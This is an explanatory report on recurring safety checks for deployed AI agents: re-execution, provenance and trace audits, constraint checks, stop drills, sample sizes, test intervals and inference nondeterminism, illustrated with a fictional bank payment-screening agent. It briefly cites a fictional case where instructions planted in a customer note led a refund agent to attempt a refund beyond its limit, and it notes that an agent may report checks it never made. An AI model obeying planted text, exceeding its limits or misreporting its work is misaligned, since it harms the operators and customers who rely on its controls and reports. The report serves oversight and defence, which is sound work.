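# Recurring safety checks on deployed AI: re-execution, provenance and trace audits, constraint checking and emergency drills

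## Why a deployed AI system has to be checked again and again

Recurring safety checks are tests, audits and exercises that an organisation repeats on an AI system while it is in service. They add to the approval that normally comes before release. That approval relies on evidence about the system as it was when tested, and AI systems change afterwards, sometimes without anyone in the organisation modifying them. Staff may rerun the system on old inputs, trace where its parts came from, reconstruct its past decisions, compare its actions with written rules, or rehearse halting it and doing its work themselves.

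A safety check has to cover more than the model. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), which proposes a method for deciding when an AI system may operate, uses the term "configured system" for a model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data, safeguards and operating context. The list should also include the people who operate it. Two firms can rent the same model and have very different configured systems, for example if one lets the model move money and the other only lets it draft letters.

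Many of the systems that now need such checks are agents, in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through software tools over several steps. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Assurance* that an agent can reach a correct final answer through faulty steps. Checking only its final answers therefore gives weak grounds for trusting the next one.

### An invented example: the payment-screening agent

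In this fictional example, a bank uses an AI agent to screen 20,000 outgoing payments in a ten-hour day, or 2,000 an hour. For each payment, the agent can check sanctions lists and the customer's profile before it holds the payment, releases it or passes it to a human analyst. Releases above €10,000, about 60 an hour, need an analyst's approval.

Six analysts handle 15 cases an hour each, or 90 in total. Approvals take up 60 of those, which leaves room for 30 payments that the agent refers to them for other reasons. Without the agent, the same six people could screen 4.5% of the traffic.

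### What changes after approval

An organisation that rents its model depends on whatever the provider serves that day. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, measured how often that changes. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints (the addresses at which providers serve particular models) and recorded the probabilities each model gave to its possible next words. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, an average of one change per endpoint every fourteen months. The hosting company Fireworks had nine of them across 14 endpoints, while OpenAI had none across 19. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, accounted for 34 of the 37, although users might expect these models to be the most stable.

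These changes are only suspected, because the providers confirmed none of them in detail and the method cannot distinguish a new model from the old model running on new hardware. But the researchers counted only large jumps, so they probably missed smaller changes.

A customer cannot easily tell from a provider's documents whether a deployed system has changed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine model providers disclose after release and found that none published enough for an outsider to verify that the model in service is the one in the safety documentation. A provider can change the weights, the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation), the safety classifiers, the retrieval sources, the tools, or the routing that decides which model answers, all without changing the public name. DeepSeek, for example, has used the name "deepseek-chat"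 for several successive versions since May 2024. The study relied on public documents and ordinary access, so it assesses what providers disclose and does not estimate how often they make secret changes.

Prompts are easier to change than models because editing a prompt takes a minute and requires no training. Chauvin and colleagues cite three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

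*Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) lists ways an agent can degrade when its surroundings change, even if no user has modified it: a tool returns its data in a new format, a search index goes stale, a permission expires, or the employee who owned the agent moves to another team. The worst of these produce no error message. If the bank's agent began reading a sanctions list that had stopped updating in March, it would keep releasing 2,000 payments an hour while every screen looked normal.

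The conditions in which the system works also change. Bank supervisors have long asked for such changes to be monitored. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US agencies, describes ongoing monitoring as evaluating how a model performs given changes in products, clients, data and market conditions. If the fictional bank opened branches in a new country, the agent would have to handle names, spellings and payment habits that were absent from its approval tests.

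The staff change last and least visibly. *AssuranceOps*, from the ship-classification and certification company DNV, identifies operators coming to rely on automation in unexpected or unsafe ways as a hazard that can emerge in service. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written at the US Defense Department and the research organisation MITRE, gives operator training as an example of work that may have to continue after fielding. Neither document measures how fast unused skills fade, but the worry that they do is reasonable in the example, where the six analysts see at most 90 payments an hour, most of them large or odd. After a year, it may be that none of them has screened an ordinary day's payments by hand.

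### Claims, evidence and the place of a recurring check

A check needs a claim to test, meaning a statement about the configured system that the check can support or refute. DNV gives the example that an autonomous ship can navigate safely when visibility drops. Kapusta and colleagues put one very broad claim at the top of their framework, that the system will achieve its intended outcomes within its scope without unacceptable risks, and have teams break it into smaller ones. One of the bank's smaller claims might be that no payment above €10,000 leaves without an analyst's prior approval.

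Evidence is anything that bears on the claim, such as test results, logs or the outcome of an exercise. Srivastava proposes that each piece of evidence carry a configuration pin (the exact versions and settings for which it holds), the test conditions and a review date. The bank's January tests used one model version and one prompt, so their results support a claim about that version and prompt. If either changes, someone has to decide whether the old results still count.

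A recurring check differs from both pre-release testing and continuous monitoring. Four of the rows below follow Srivastava's division of the work that continues after deployment. This report adds the first row and the bank's examples.

| Activity | When | What it can establish | At the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test before release | Before approval | Whether the claims held for the version under test | Staff run the agent on past payments whose correct handling they know |
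| Continuous monitoring | Constantly, or at short intervals | Whether a signal has crossed a preset threshold | An alarm sounds when the number of held payments doubles |
| Scheduled challenge | Monthly to yearly, depending on the stakes | Whether safeguards and monitors still work under realistic failure | Staff order the agent to halt and confirm that payments stop |
| Event-triggered reassessment | After a change, an incident or a near miss | Whether particular evidence still holds | The provider announces a new version and the team repeats its tests |
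| Calendar review | When evidence or an authorisation reaches its end date | Whether both are still current | A manager renews or withdraws the agent's permission to release payments |

Recurring checks are either scheduled or triggered by events, and the calendar review ensures that somebody does them. Srivastava offers the intervals as illustrative defaults, and nobody has yet tested the whole method in practice.

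Even good, continuous monitoring cannot replace the other checks, because it only detects what happens. Suppose the password behind the bank's emergency stop expired in April. Nobody has pressed the stop since, so the dashboard still shows no problem. Engineers call this a latent fault, meaning a fault in a safeguard that stays hidden until someone tests the safeguard or needs it. Srivastava makes the same point in general terms, that monitoring does not show that controls work. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a review of research on agent validation, likewise treats monitoring in service as a necessary layer that cannot replace other evidence.

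### Where the practice comes from

Safety engineers in aviation and the car industry have long worked to standards such as DO-178C and ISO 26262, and they argue from evidence that a system is acceptably safe for its intended use. Zhao notes in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* that this tradition developed for projects with fixed phases. It produces a document that describes the system at one point in time, and a certification process that takes years does not suit a team that deploys a new model every week.

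The practice of rechecking a model after approval comes partly from banking. US supervisors issued guidance on model risk in 2011 and replaced it in April 2026. Under the new guidance, banks generally validate a model before first using it. They then compare its outputs with actual outcomes and keep monitoring its performance. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from this guidance, saying that both are novel and evolving rapidly. A US bank with a payment-screening agent like the one above would therefore have to design its checks under its own risk-management rules.

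Software operations provides automatic tests that run at every change, version records, and a quick way to return to the previous release. DNV argues that these practices keep a model running reliably but do not show whether the system is safe and fit for its purpose.

Recent work combines these strands under the name continuous assurance. Levy and Berger define it, for AI agents, as a process that an organisation repeats to gather evidence on whether an agent is still fit for use, to notice when it has broken or got worse, and to pass the findings to the person who has to act on them. They started from a case in the legal department of a large aerospace company, where employees without engineering training had built an agent for sensitive work. When someone asked how anybody would notice if the agent stopped working correctly, and who would get the alert, nobody knew.

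The definition is modest because Levy and Berger aim to catch operational failures before users rely on bad output, not to prove an agent correct. They tested the idea on six scenarios that they wrote themselves, so their trial shows that it is workable but gives no detection rate. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) goes further by limiting what an agent may do to what current evidence and conditions still justify. This approach is probably more useful for the bank, because a failed check need not mean switching the agent off. The bank could still let the agent put payments on hold but take away its power to release them.

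### The checks and the questions they answer

- Does the system repeat itself? In re-execution, a team runs the same input again under stated conditions and compares the result with the record. A system with the property called determinism would give the same output every time, and many AI systems lack it, so part of the work lies in telling ordinary variation from a real change.
- What is it made of? In a provenance audit, staff establish which model, prompt, tools and data are actually in use, and the documented origin and history of each. At the bank they would want to know which copy of the sanctions list the agent reads and who last edited its instructions.
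- What did it do? Auditors reconstruct single decisions from the decision trace, the ordered record of inputs, tool calls, returned values, approvals and outputs. They can then see whether the agent consulted the sanctions list before it released a payment or only reported that it had.
- Did it stay within the rules? A formal constraint is a rule precise enough for software to decide whether an action, or a sequence of actions, breaks it. The bank's approval rule for payments above €10,000 can take this form; "treat customers fairly" cannot, at least not without a great deal of further definition.
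- Can people stop it? In a stop drill, staff order the system to halt and confirm from independent evidence that it has. For the bank, that means looking at whether money is still leaving, and not at whether the agent's status light has turned red.
- Can people replace it? In a takeover drill, people do the system's work without it for a set period. With capacity for 90 cases an hour against 2,000 payments, the bank's analysts would also have to practise choosing which payments to leave waiting.

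### Matching a specification and being safe

A successful check may show that the system matches its specification, that the specification is right, or that the outcome is safe. Most checks test only the first.

An auditor checking the approval rule samples releases above €10,000 and finds that an analyst approved every one before the money left. In that sample, the system matched its specification. Suppose a customer then sends €45,000 to a front company in five payments of €9,000. The agent releases all five on its own and breaks no rule. Re-execution would give the same five releases, the traces would be complete, and software enforcing the €10,000 limit would flag nothing. The fault is in the rule, and somebody has to look for it using knowledge from outside the system, such as how launderers split payments.

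Even a well-chosen rule does not guarantee a good outcome. An analyst with 15 cases an hour has four minutes for each. A hurried approval satisfies the rule as fully as a careful one, and the money may still reach a sanctioned party. The Federal Reserve's guidance gives a related warning that even a sound, accurate conventional model can carry high risk if people misapply it.

Srivastava gives the distinction a mathematical form, building on earlier work with Tanmay Sah. For one kind of failure in a given configured system, the expected loss per use is

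E[L] = P(F) × P(H | F) × E[S | F and H]

where F is the failure, H is the event that the failure leads to harm after the safeguards have acted, and S is the severity of that harm. An invented comparison from the same paper shows why the factors need separate evidence. A fictional agent fails in 4% of sessions, 80% of the failures cause harm, and the average harm is 60 units, so the expected loss is 1.92 units a session. Adding an independent limit check outside the model cuts the share of harmful failures to 1%. The average harm rises to 70, because the cases that still get through are the larger ones, and the expected loss falls to 0.028. The model fails exactly as often as before. A team that only tested the model's answers would see no difference between the two systems, and a team that never tested the limit check would have no grounds for relying on the lower figure.

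Drills and tests of safeguards supply evidence about the middle factor, which is one reason to run them alongside the audits. But the formula covers only harm that begins with a failure. Srivastava separately treats harm from behaviour that meets every claim, as the probability of such harm times its severity. This kind of harm includes the five payments of €9,000 and the small business that closes because the agent, following its instructions correctly, held its incoming loan for two weeks. The bank would need investigators' later findings and customers' complaints to learn about such cases, because the agent's records would show only correct decisions.

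## Writing the checklist: claims, thresholds, sample sizes and intervals

A recurring check usually starts as a worry. Someone at the bank asks what would happen if the agent released a large payment that nobody had reviewed, and a manager adds a line to a list. That line is useful only if two people could carry it out months apart, without speaking to each other, and agree on whether the system passed. This takes careful wording and then some arithmetic to decide how many cases to examine and how often.

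### From a worry to an item

The bank's first draft of a checklist item might read, "Check regularly that large payments have proper approval." A busy tester could look at five payments, see nothing odd and tick the box. The item leaves "large" and "proper" undefined. Nobody would know what to do if the tester found an unapproved payment, and a year later there would be no record of what had been checked.

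The table turns the same worry into a full item. All its versions, dates and figures are invented.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | No payment above €10,000 leaves the bank without an analyst's prior approval |
| Configuration pin | Model version of 12 January; prompt 14; payment tool 3.2; approval service 2.1; list of authorised approvers of 1 March |
| Procedure | (a) Match every release above €10,000 in last month's payment ledger to an approval with an earlier time. (b) In a test copy of the system, submit 299 varied payments above €10,000 without approval |
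| Threshold, fixed in advance | No unmatched release in (a); no payment goes through in (b) |
| Owner | Head of payment operations, with a named deputy |
| Retained evidence | Ledger extract, approval records, the 299 test payments and the system's response to each |
| Expiry | 35 days after the test, or earlier if a component in the pin changes |
| Action on failure | Within one hour, the agent loses the power to release payments above €10,000, and analysts release them by hand |

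The claim is specific enough to be proved false. Srivastava calls a claim like this categorical, meaning one violation refutes it, however many payments went through correctly. Other claims concern rates, such as "the agent wrongly releases fewer than 1 in 100 payments that it should hold", and need a numerical threshold.

Software can match all the releases above €10,000, about 600 a day, so the bank has no reason to sample them. But a clean ledger might only mean that the agent never tried to release an unapproved payment that month, in which case nothing tested the approval service. Part (b) therefore forces an attempt. Srivastava illustrates the need for this with a fictional refund agent. In 3 of 20 tests, instructions planted in a customer note led the model to attempt a refund above its limit. The team then added a check on the server, outside the model's control. The planted notes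 still led to forbidden attempts, but none of 60 forced attempts completed. The bank likewise needs to know both whether its agent attempts unapproved releases and whether the approval service blocks them.

Fixing the threshold beforehand stops people from changing it to fit the result. Otherwise, a team that finds two unapproved releases will quickly come up with reasons why two is acceptable. For claims about rates, Srivastava counts the claim as supported only if the upper confidence limit of the result (explained below) is at or under the threshold. If the test finds too little evidence either way, he treats the claim as unresolved, not as safe. Each checklist item therefore needs a third possible answer besides pass and fail. Levy and Berger's prototype auditor, an AI assistant that assesses other agents, also allows for a third answer. In two of its six trial scenarios, the right answer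 was that the available evidence could not settle the question. In one, the auditor could not establish whether a source was fresh, and in the other, it could not inspect the agent's private configuration.

The owner has to be a person who still works at the organisation. Levy and Berger treat the lack of a valid owner as a failure in itself and would not call an agent without one ready for operational use. Srivastava gives evidence a date by which someone must review it and, optionally, a hard end date. He does not let an authorisation run beyond the hard end date of any evidence it depends on.

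Checklist writers probably get the action on failure wrong more often than any other part, because it is easy to write down an action that nobody will dare to take. If the item told staff to switch the agent off, six analysts who can together handle 90 payments an hour would face 2,000, and a manager would look for reasons to doubt the test. Taking away the agent's power over large releases is much easier, since the analysts already look at each of those payments.

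An agent that summarises meeting notes does not need this much written detail for each concern. Levy and Berger propose a shorter "readiness contract" for agents built by staff without engineering training, which lists observable minimum conditions. Their example for a document-reading agent has five conditions: the agent can reach its sources, typical queries return current material, the tools return the expected fields, the output has its required parts, and the agent has a valid owner. An agent that fails one of these may still give a correct answer next time, but the organisation has grounds to stop relying on it.

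### How many cases to examine

The number 299 in the table comes from a short calculation. Suppose the safeguard fails in a fraction p of attempts. One attempt comes out clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all come out clean with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were large, a long clean run would take remarkable luck. The tester chooses a confidence level c, usually 95%, and rules out every value of p for which a clean run would have had a probability below 1 − c. The largest value that survives satisfies

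(1 − p)^n = 1 − c

and solving for p gives the zero-failure bound:

p = 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n)

At 95% confidence this is close to 3/n. The three trial counts in the next table come from Srivastava. The other columns apply them to a different claim at the bank, that the agent decides payments correctly. To check that claim, an analyst has to judge every sampled case, at the usual 15 an hour.

| Clean trials | Failure rate is below | Wrong decisions a day that this still allows | Analyst hours |
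|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 10% | just under 2,000 | 2 |
| 299 | 1% | just under 200 | 20 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | just under 20 | 200 |

Tightening the bound tenfold takes ten times the work. In the example, the analysts have no spare hours, so even the middle row means overtime. To promise fewer than 20 wrong payments a day, a bank needs about 200 hours of expert checking per round and must find no errors in the sample.

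The 95% means that if the true failure rate were at or above the bound, at most one such test in twenty would show no failures. It does not mean that the system has a 95% chance of being good enough.

A tester cannot respond to a failure by starting again. A system that fails in exactly 1% of cases has about a 5% chance of passing 299 trials without a failure, but over ten attempts the chance of at least one clean run rises to about 40%. If the bank wants to tolerate one failure, it has to decide that before testing and enlarge the sample. 473 trials with at most one failure support the same 1% bound.

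The item should also name the type of interval. The formula above gives a one-sided bound. Srivastava's worked example uses two-sided intervals, which give a higher upper bound: 13.7% instead of 11.3% for the failure rate after 25 clean trials. With a two-sided interval, getting the upper bound below 10% takes 36 clean trials instead of 29.

When planning a sample, the bank will also want to know how likely it is to catch a fault of a given size. Suppose a change in the sanctions list makes the agent mishandle 0.5% of payments, or 100 a day. The chance that a random sample of 300 contains at least one of them is

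1 − (1 − 0.005)^300 = 1 − 0.222 = 0.778

or about 78%. So roughly two samples in nine would miss a fault that spoils 100 payments every day. Raising the chance to 95% takes 598 payments. Two monthly samples of 300 would do about as well together, but a fault that only the second one catches has by then gone on for a month longer, at 100 payments a day.

### What the sample has to look like

All this assumes that the trials are independent and drawn from real use, and both conditions are easy to break without noticing. An approval service is ordinary software that treats similar payments alike, so 299 copies of one transfer amount to little more than one trial. This is why part (b) of the item calls for varied payments. Real payments may not be independent either. If the agent's tool for reading customer profiles fails for one afternoon, all the errors will occur then, and a sample of 300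 payments from a single morning will contain none of them.

A sample from real use can also include too few of the cases that matter most. Releases above €10,000 are 3% of the bank's traffic, so a random sample of 300 payments would include about nine of them. If all nine are clean, the upper bound on their failure rate is still 28%. To learn anything useful about large payments, the bank has to sample them separately.

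The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every wrong decision. If they miss one error in five, a fault affecting 0.5% of payments is detectable in only 0.4%, and the chance of catching it with 300 samples falls from 78% to about 70%.

Attackers are a harder case because they can raise the failure rate without anyone at the bank changing anything. A launderer who learns that the agent trusts a certain kind of invoice will send more of them. Srivastava therefore limits results about misuse to the version tested and the amount of effort the testers put into attacking it. The 2,995 clean trials from last spring are much weaker evidence about deliberate abuse than the 0.1% suggests.

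### How often to test a safeguard

Sampling finds faults that show up in everyday decisions. The bank's emergency stop needs a different calculation, because a fault in it can go unnoticed for months.

Suppose such faults occur at a rate of λ a year, and that staff test the stop every T years and repair whatever they find at once. Immediately after a test the stop works. After a time t, the probability that it has broken is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt while λt is small. The probability thus climbs in nearly a straight line from zero to λT, and then the next test resets it. The average height of such a line is half its final height, so

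average unavailability ≈ λT/2

The exact average over the interval is 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT). It is lower than the average of λt because λt also includes later faults in a stop that is already broken.

The next table uses an invented rate of 0.5 faults a year. Its last column shows how often Srivastava would retest safeguards by default, depending on the priority of the harm they guard against.

| Test interval | λT/2 | Exact | Default for |
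|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 2.1% | 2.1% | Highest priority |
| Three months | 6.3% | 6.0% | Second |
| Six months | 12.5% | 11.5% | Third |
| One year | 25% | 21% | Lowest |

With yearly tests, then, the stop would be broken in about one in five emergencies that occur at random times. That risk seems too high if a test takes an hour. An organisation that puts its own fault rate into the formula could get quite different intervals from these defaults.

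However, the bank rarely knows the fault rate. If it has tested the stop every month for two years and found no fault, the reasoning behind the zero-failure bound gives an upper limit of about 3/2, or 1.5 faults a year. At that rate, the stop would be out of order about 6% of the time even with monthly tests. Two years without a fault are therefore reassuring, but they do not establish the 2% in the table.

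A test may also find only some of the faults. Pressing the stop in a test copy of the system shows that the button and the software behind it work. It would not reveal that the live system's password has expired. Suppose the monthly test can find a fraction d of all faults and a thorough yearly test on the live system finds the rest. With L for the interval between thorough tests, the approximation becomes

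average unavailability ≈ d × λT/2 + (1 − d) × λL/2

If the monthly test finds 80% of faults, the two parts are 1.7% and 5%. The total of 6.7% is three times what the bank would calculate if it assumed the monthly test found every fault. Running the partial test every week lowers the total only to 5.4%, while running the thorough test twice a year lowers it to 4.2%. If the bank never runs a thorough test, the undetected faults accumulate, and after three years the probability that one of them has disabled the stop is about 26%.

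Levy and Berger point out that frequent checks shorten the delay before someone notices a fault but add expense and noise. A test can also take the safeguard out of action for a time τ. This adds τ/T to its unavailability, and the total is lowest when T = √(2τ/λ). For a one-hour test and a fault rate λ of 0.5 a year, the best interval is about eight days. Testing more often than that would make the safeguard less available.

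These figures assume that faults arrive at a steady rate, that repairs work, and that whatever causes the emergency does not also break the stop. The last assumption is the weakest, since one network outage could easily cause an emergency and break the stop.

### Retesting when something changes

The calendar alone is a clumsy trigger. If the bank changes its prompt the day after a test, waiting 35 days makes no sense, but neither does repeating every test because somebody fixed a spelling mistake. Srivastava proposes that each piece of evidence declare which components it depends on and how strongly. When a component changes, the effect on the evidence follows from the strength of the dependence and the size of the change:

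| Evidence depends on the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| To a relevant degree | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripherally | No effect | No effect | Review |

A review means a person confirms that the evidence still holds. Evidence marked for retest can keep supporting the existing authorisation until a stated deadline, but it cannot support any new decision until someone has rerun the test. Invalid evidence no longer supports the claim, which becomes unresolved again.

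Suppose the bank's provider moves it to a new model version, which is a major change. The evidence that no large payment leaves without approval depends critically on the approval service and, if that service really is outside the model's control, only peripherally on the model. A person spends an afternoon reviewing this evidence and probably needs to do nothing more. The evidence that the agent recognises misspelt names on the sanctions list depends critically on the model, so it becomes invalid. The bank then has to decide urgently whether the agent may go on releasing payments while the team repeats the test.

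Srivastava admits that the scheme does not track how small changes accumulate, so twenty patches to a prompt could each count as having no effect. Someone also has to judge what counts as a patch, and the length of an edit is a bad guide with language models, because removing the word "never" from a prompt barely changes the text but may greatly change the agent's behaviour. It would be safer to classify a prompt edit as minor rather than a patch until a short set of test cases has shown otherwise. Evidence that declares no dependencies is retested after any change larger than a patch, which is sensible because nobody should benefit from forgetting to list them.

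A larger problem is that the table only works when someone knows about the change. Abraham and Bucknall found that model providers do not publish enough for a customer to verify which version is in service. The expiry date is therefore still needed to cover unannounced changes.

Like the rest of the method, which comes from a 2026 preprint by one independent researcher, the table is untested. Srivastava demonstrated it only on the fictional refund agent, and he lists the cost of keeping such records as an open question. The underlying idea, that evidence should lapse when the thing it depends on changes, seems sound with or without this particular table.

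### Periods fixed by law

An organisation might hope that the law would settle the intervals. For most organisations that use AI, it does not.

Illinois has the most definite schedule, set by Senate Bill 315, which became the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act's main safety section. A company that first qualifies later gets 90 days before the duty begins. The term "large frontier developer" covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. The Act therefore covers firms that build the most powerful models but would not cover a bank that rents one. The auditor also examines whether the developer followed its own published safety framework and the Act's reporting rules, which is quite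 different from testing whether a deployed system still works.

Another part of the Act is closer to a good checklist item because it in effect combines an expiry date with a change trigger. From 2027, these developers must keep a current disclosure statement on file with Illinois's emergency management agency. They must renew it every year, when the model's ownership changes, or when the information in it materially changes, whichever comes first.

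The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems whose uses Annex III of the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to those connected with regulated products under Annex I. Most systems already in service before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030. Operators of older systems therefore have a reason to keep careful records of changes, but also an incentive to put off improvements.

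American bank supervisors let the timing and frequency of validation vary with a model's purpose, its method and how often it changes. This is set out in the Federal Reserve's guidance of April 2026, which replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. The new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the supervisors expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also replaced a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering, which is close to the fictional agent's work. However, the guidance does not cover the agent, because footnote 3 excludes generative and agentic AI models. The consultancy KPMG reports that the agencies plan to ask for information on such models, so the exclusion may change.

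It is unwise to build a checklist around a statute, because the statute can change. Colorado's first AI law would have required organisations that deploy certain systems to carry out an annual impact assessment. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) reports that the state replaced that law in May 2026, before it had taken effect, and dropped the annual assessment. A company that had scheduled a yearly review only because of the law would now have no reason to hold it, though the risk would be unchanged.

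### Whether checklists work

No trial has yet compared organisations with and without recurring checklists for AI systems. The best evidence on checklists comes from surgery, and it is mixed.

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which a team goes through aloud at three points: before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients at eight hospitals before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 afterwards. The hospitals were in eight countries, rich and poor. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11% to 7%.

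Five years later, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) studied the adoption of such checklists across a whole health system. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* compares about 109,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before adoption with about 106,000 in the three months after. After adjustment for differences between patients, deaths within 30 days went from 0.71% to 0.65%, and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

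The Ontario study's 95% interval for the odds of death ran from a fall of 20% to a rise of 3%. This is consistent with a modest benefit but not with anything like the halving in the earlier study, so Ontario's sample size alone doesn't explain the difference. The earlier study had no comparison group, so part of the fall it found could have come from other improvements during the same months or from the researchers' attention. Ontario's death rate also started less than half as high, which left less room for improvement.

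But the most convincing explanation is that the two studies measured different things. In the eight hospitals, local teams introduced the checklist with training, and observers recorded whether staff carried out six basic safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time. The checklist changed what staff did, raising the share of operations with all six steps from 34% to 57%. Ontario's hospitals were under pressure from a provincial rule to report publicly how often they used a checklist. They reported very high use, but the researchers had no observers in the operating rooms. In *The Checklist Conundrum*, an editorial that accompanied the Ontario study, the surgeon Lucian Leape argued that the checklist probably failed there because many teams had not really used it.

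A later randomised trial supports this reading. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015) introduced the WHO checklist to surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals in random order, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths also fell, but the drop was not statistically significant. It seems that a checklist can prevent harm when people carry out its steps, but that requiring one and reporting how often staff ticked it may achieve very little.

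This is the practical reason for the bank to keep the ledger extract and the 299 responses as evidence, since a tick alone would look the same whether or not anyone had done the work. The bank can also test the checkers. Srivastava gives no credit to human oversight until someone has measured it with planted errors at a realistic workload, and the same rule suits a checklist. Once a quarter, a colleague could remove one approval record from the tester's copy of the data. If the tester still reports no unmatched releases, either they did not run the match or the match does not work.

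## Re-running a model to see whether it gives the same output

Re-execution is the most direct check on a deployed model, but most language models, as companies normally serve them, do not give exactly the same output when re-run on the same input. A team needs to know what causes this variation before it can interpret a different answer.

### Why identical requests get different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the serving software picks a token partly at random. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. Identical requests often produce different answers even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the token with the highest logit.

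The differences start with rounding. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4 from left to right. It first gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but they add many numbers to produce each logit. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives eight numbers whose sum can take 102 different values depending on the order of addition.

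Thinking Machines Lab argues that the order of addition changes mainly because the number of requests a server is handling changes. The server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the routines that do the arithmetic, known as kernels, divide the work differently for different batch sizes. With a large batch, each core of the GPU, the type of chip that runs most of these models, can add up a whole sum by itself. With a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the kernel splits each sum into parts and combines the partial totals at the end. One customer's output therefore depends on how many requests other customers are sending at the same time. A common explanation is instead that the cores work in parallel and add their numbers in whatever order they finish. The lab rejects this as the main cause because a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times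 produces the same bits every time.

The company asked the open-weight model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Each new token depends on the earlier ones, so small differences like this lead to different text later in the answer.

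Such differences can also change a final answer. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server running SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, and the answers to 33 of 1,319 school-level maths problems (2.5%) changed. The fictional bank's agent does a very different task, so applying the same rate to it is only a guess, but it would mean that about 500 of its 20,000 daily decisions depend on how busy the server is.

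Factors other than load can also change the output. Many large models use a "mixture of experts", in which each token passes through only a few of the model's sub-networks. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) points out that each expert has limited capacity, so which experts handle a token can depend on what other people's requests contain. A different type of GPU, or a new version of the driver or software library, may use kernels that add numbers in a different order. At temperatures above zero, the software draws random numbers from a generator that starts from a value called the seed. A re-run with a different seed will usually give a different answer even if everything else is the same.

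### The cost of exact repetition

Thinking Machines Lab removed the effect of load by writing batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The new kernels were slower, however. In a separate test with a smaller model, a server took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with its usual kernels and 55 seconds with the new ones, or 42 seconds after the engineers improved one of them.

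Two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, now offer this as an option. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documentation lists support for many NVIDIA chips and some from AMD and Intel, but an earlier version covered only newer NVIDIA chips such as the H100. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* page describes a similar mode, which is off by default and also works at temperatures above zero if the user supplies a seed.

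Estimates of the slowdown from deterministic inference vary widely. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives an average of 34% for SGLang. On two larger models spread over four GPUs, Xin and colleagues found that each output token took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long in SGLang's deterministic mode as with its standard settings, and 2.8 to 10.3 times as long in vLLM's. They were presenting a faster alternative, which took only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long, so they had some incentive to make the existing modes look slow. The tests also used different models, chips and loads, so an organisation would do best to measure the slowdown on its own traffic.

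A server can be especially slow when it handles both ordinary requests and requests that must be repeatable. In one case in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed determinism forced its whole batch through slower kernels and cut throughput by 56%. This slowdown may shrink, since *CoRun* (2026) keeps the fast kernels and pads the batches to control their shape, which raised throughput by 15% to 324% over batch-invariant methods.

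A team should also test whether its serving software's deterministic mode works with its own model. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared logits bit for bit while varying the batch size, the way the server split up a prompt, and its reuse of earlier work. They also compared text that the model generated with the same text fed in as a prompt. With the small model Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's deterministic mode passed all 784 comparisons. SGLang's mode also passed them all with one of the two attention kernels tested, but with the other, generated and fed-in text matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons. With another small model, Gemma 3 4B, both programs' modes produced mismatches in every category. Qin and colleagues do not call these mismatches bugs, because batch invariance is a narrower property than the full determinism they tested for.

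### Checking for an exact match

When a set-up reproduces its outputs exactly, a team checking an answer in principle only has to run the request again and compare the two outputs byte for byte. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifiable AI service that uses this check. To hold the conditions fixed, each request names the software package, GPU type, driver version, sampling settings and seed, and can include digital fingerprints of any documents or tool results that the prompt refers to. The operator then signs a receipt containing fingerprints of the request and the output.

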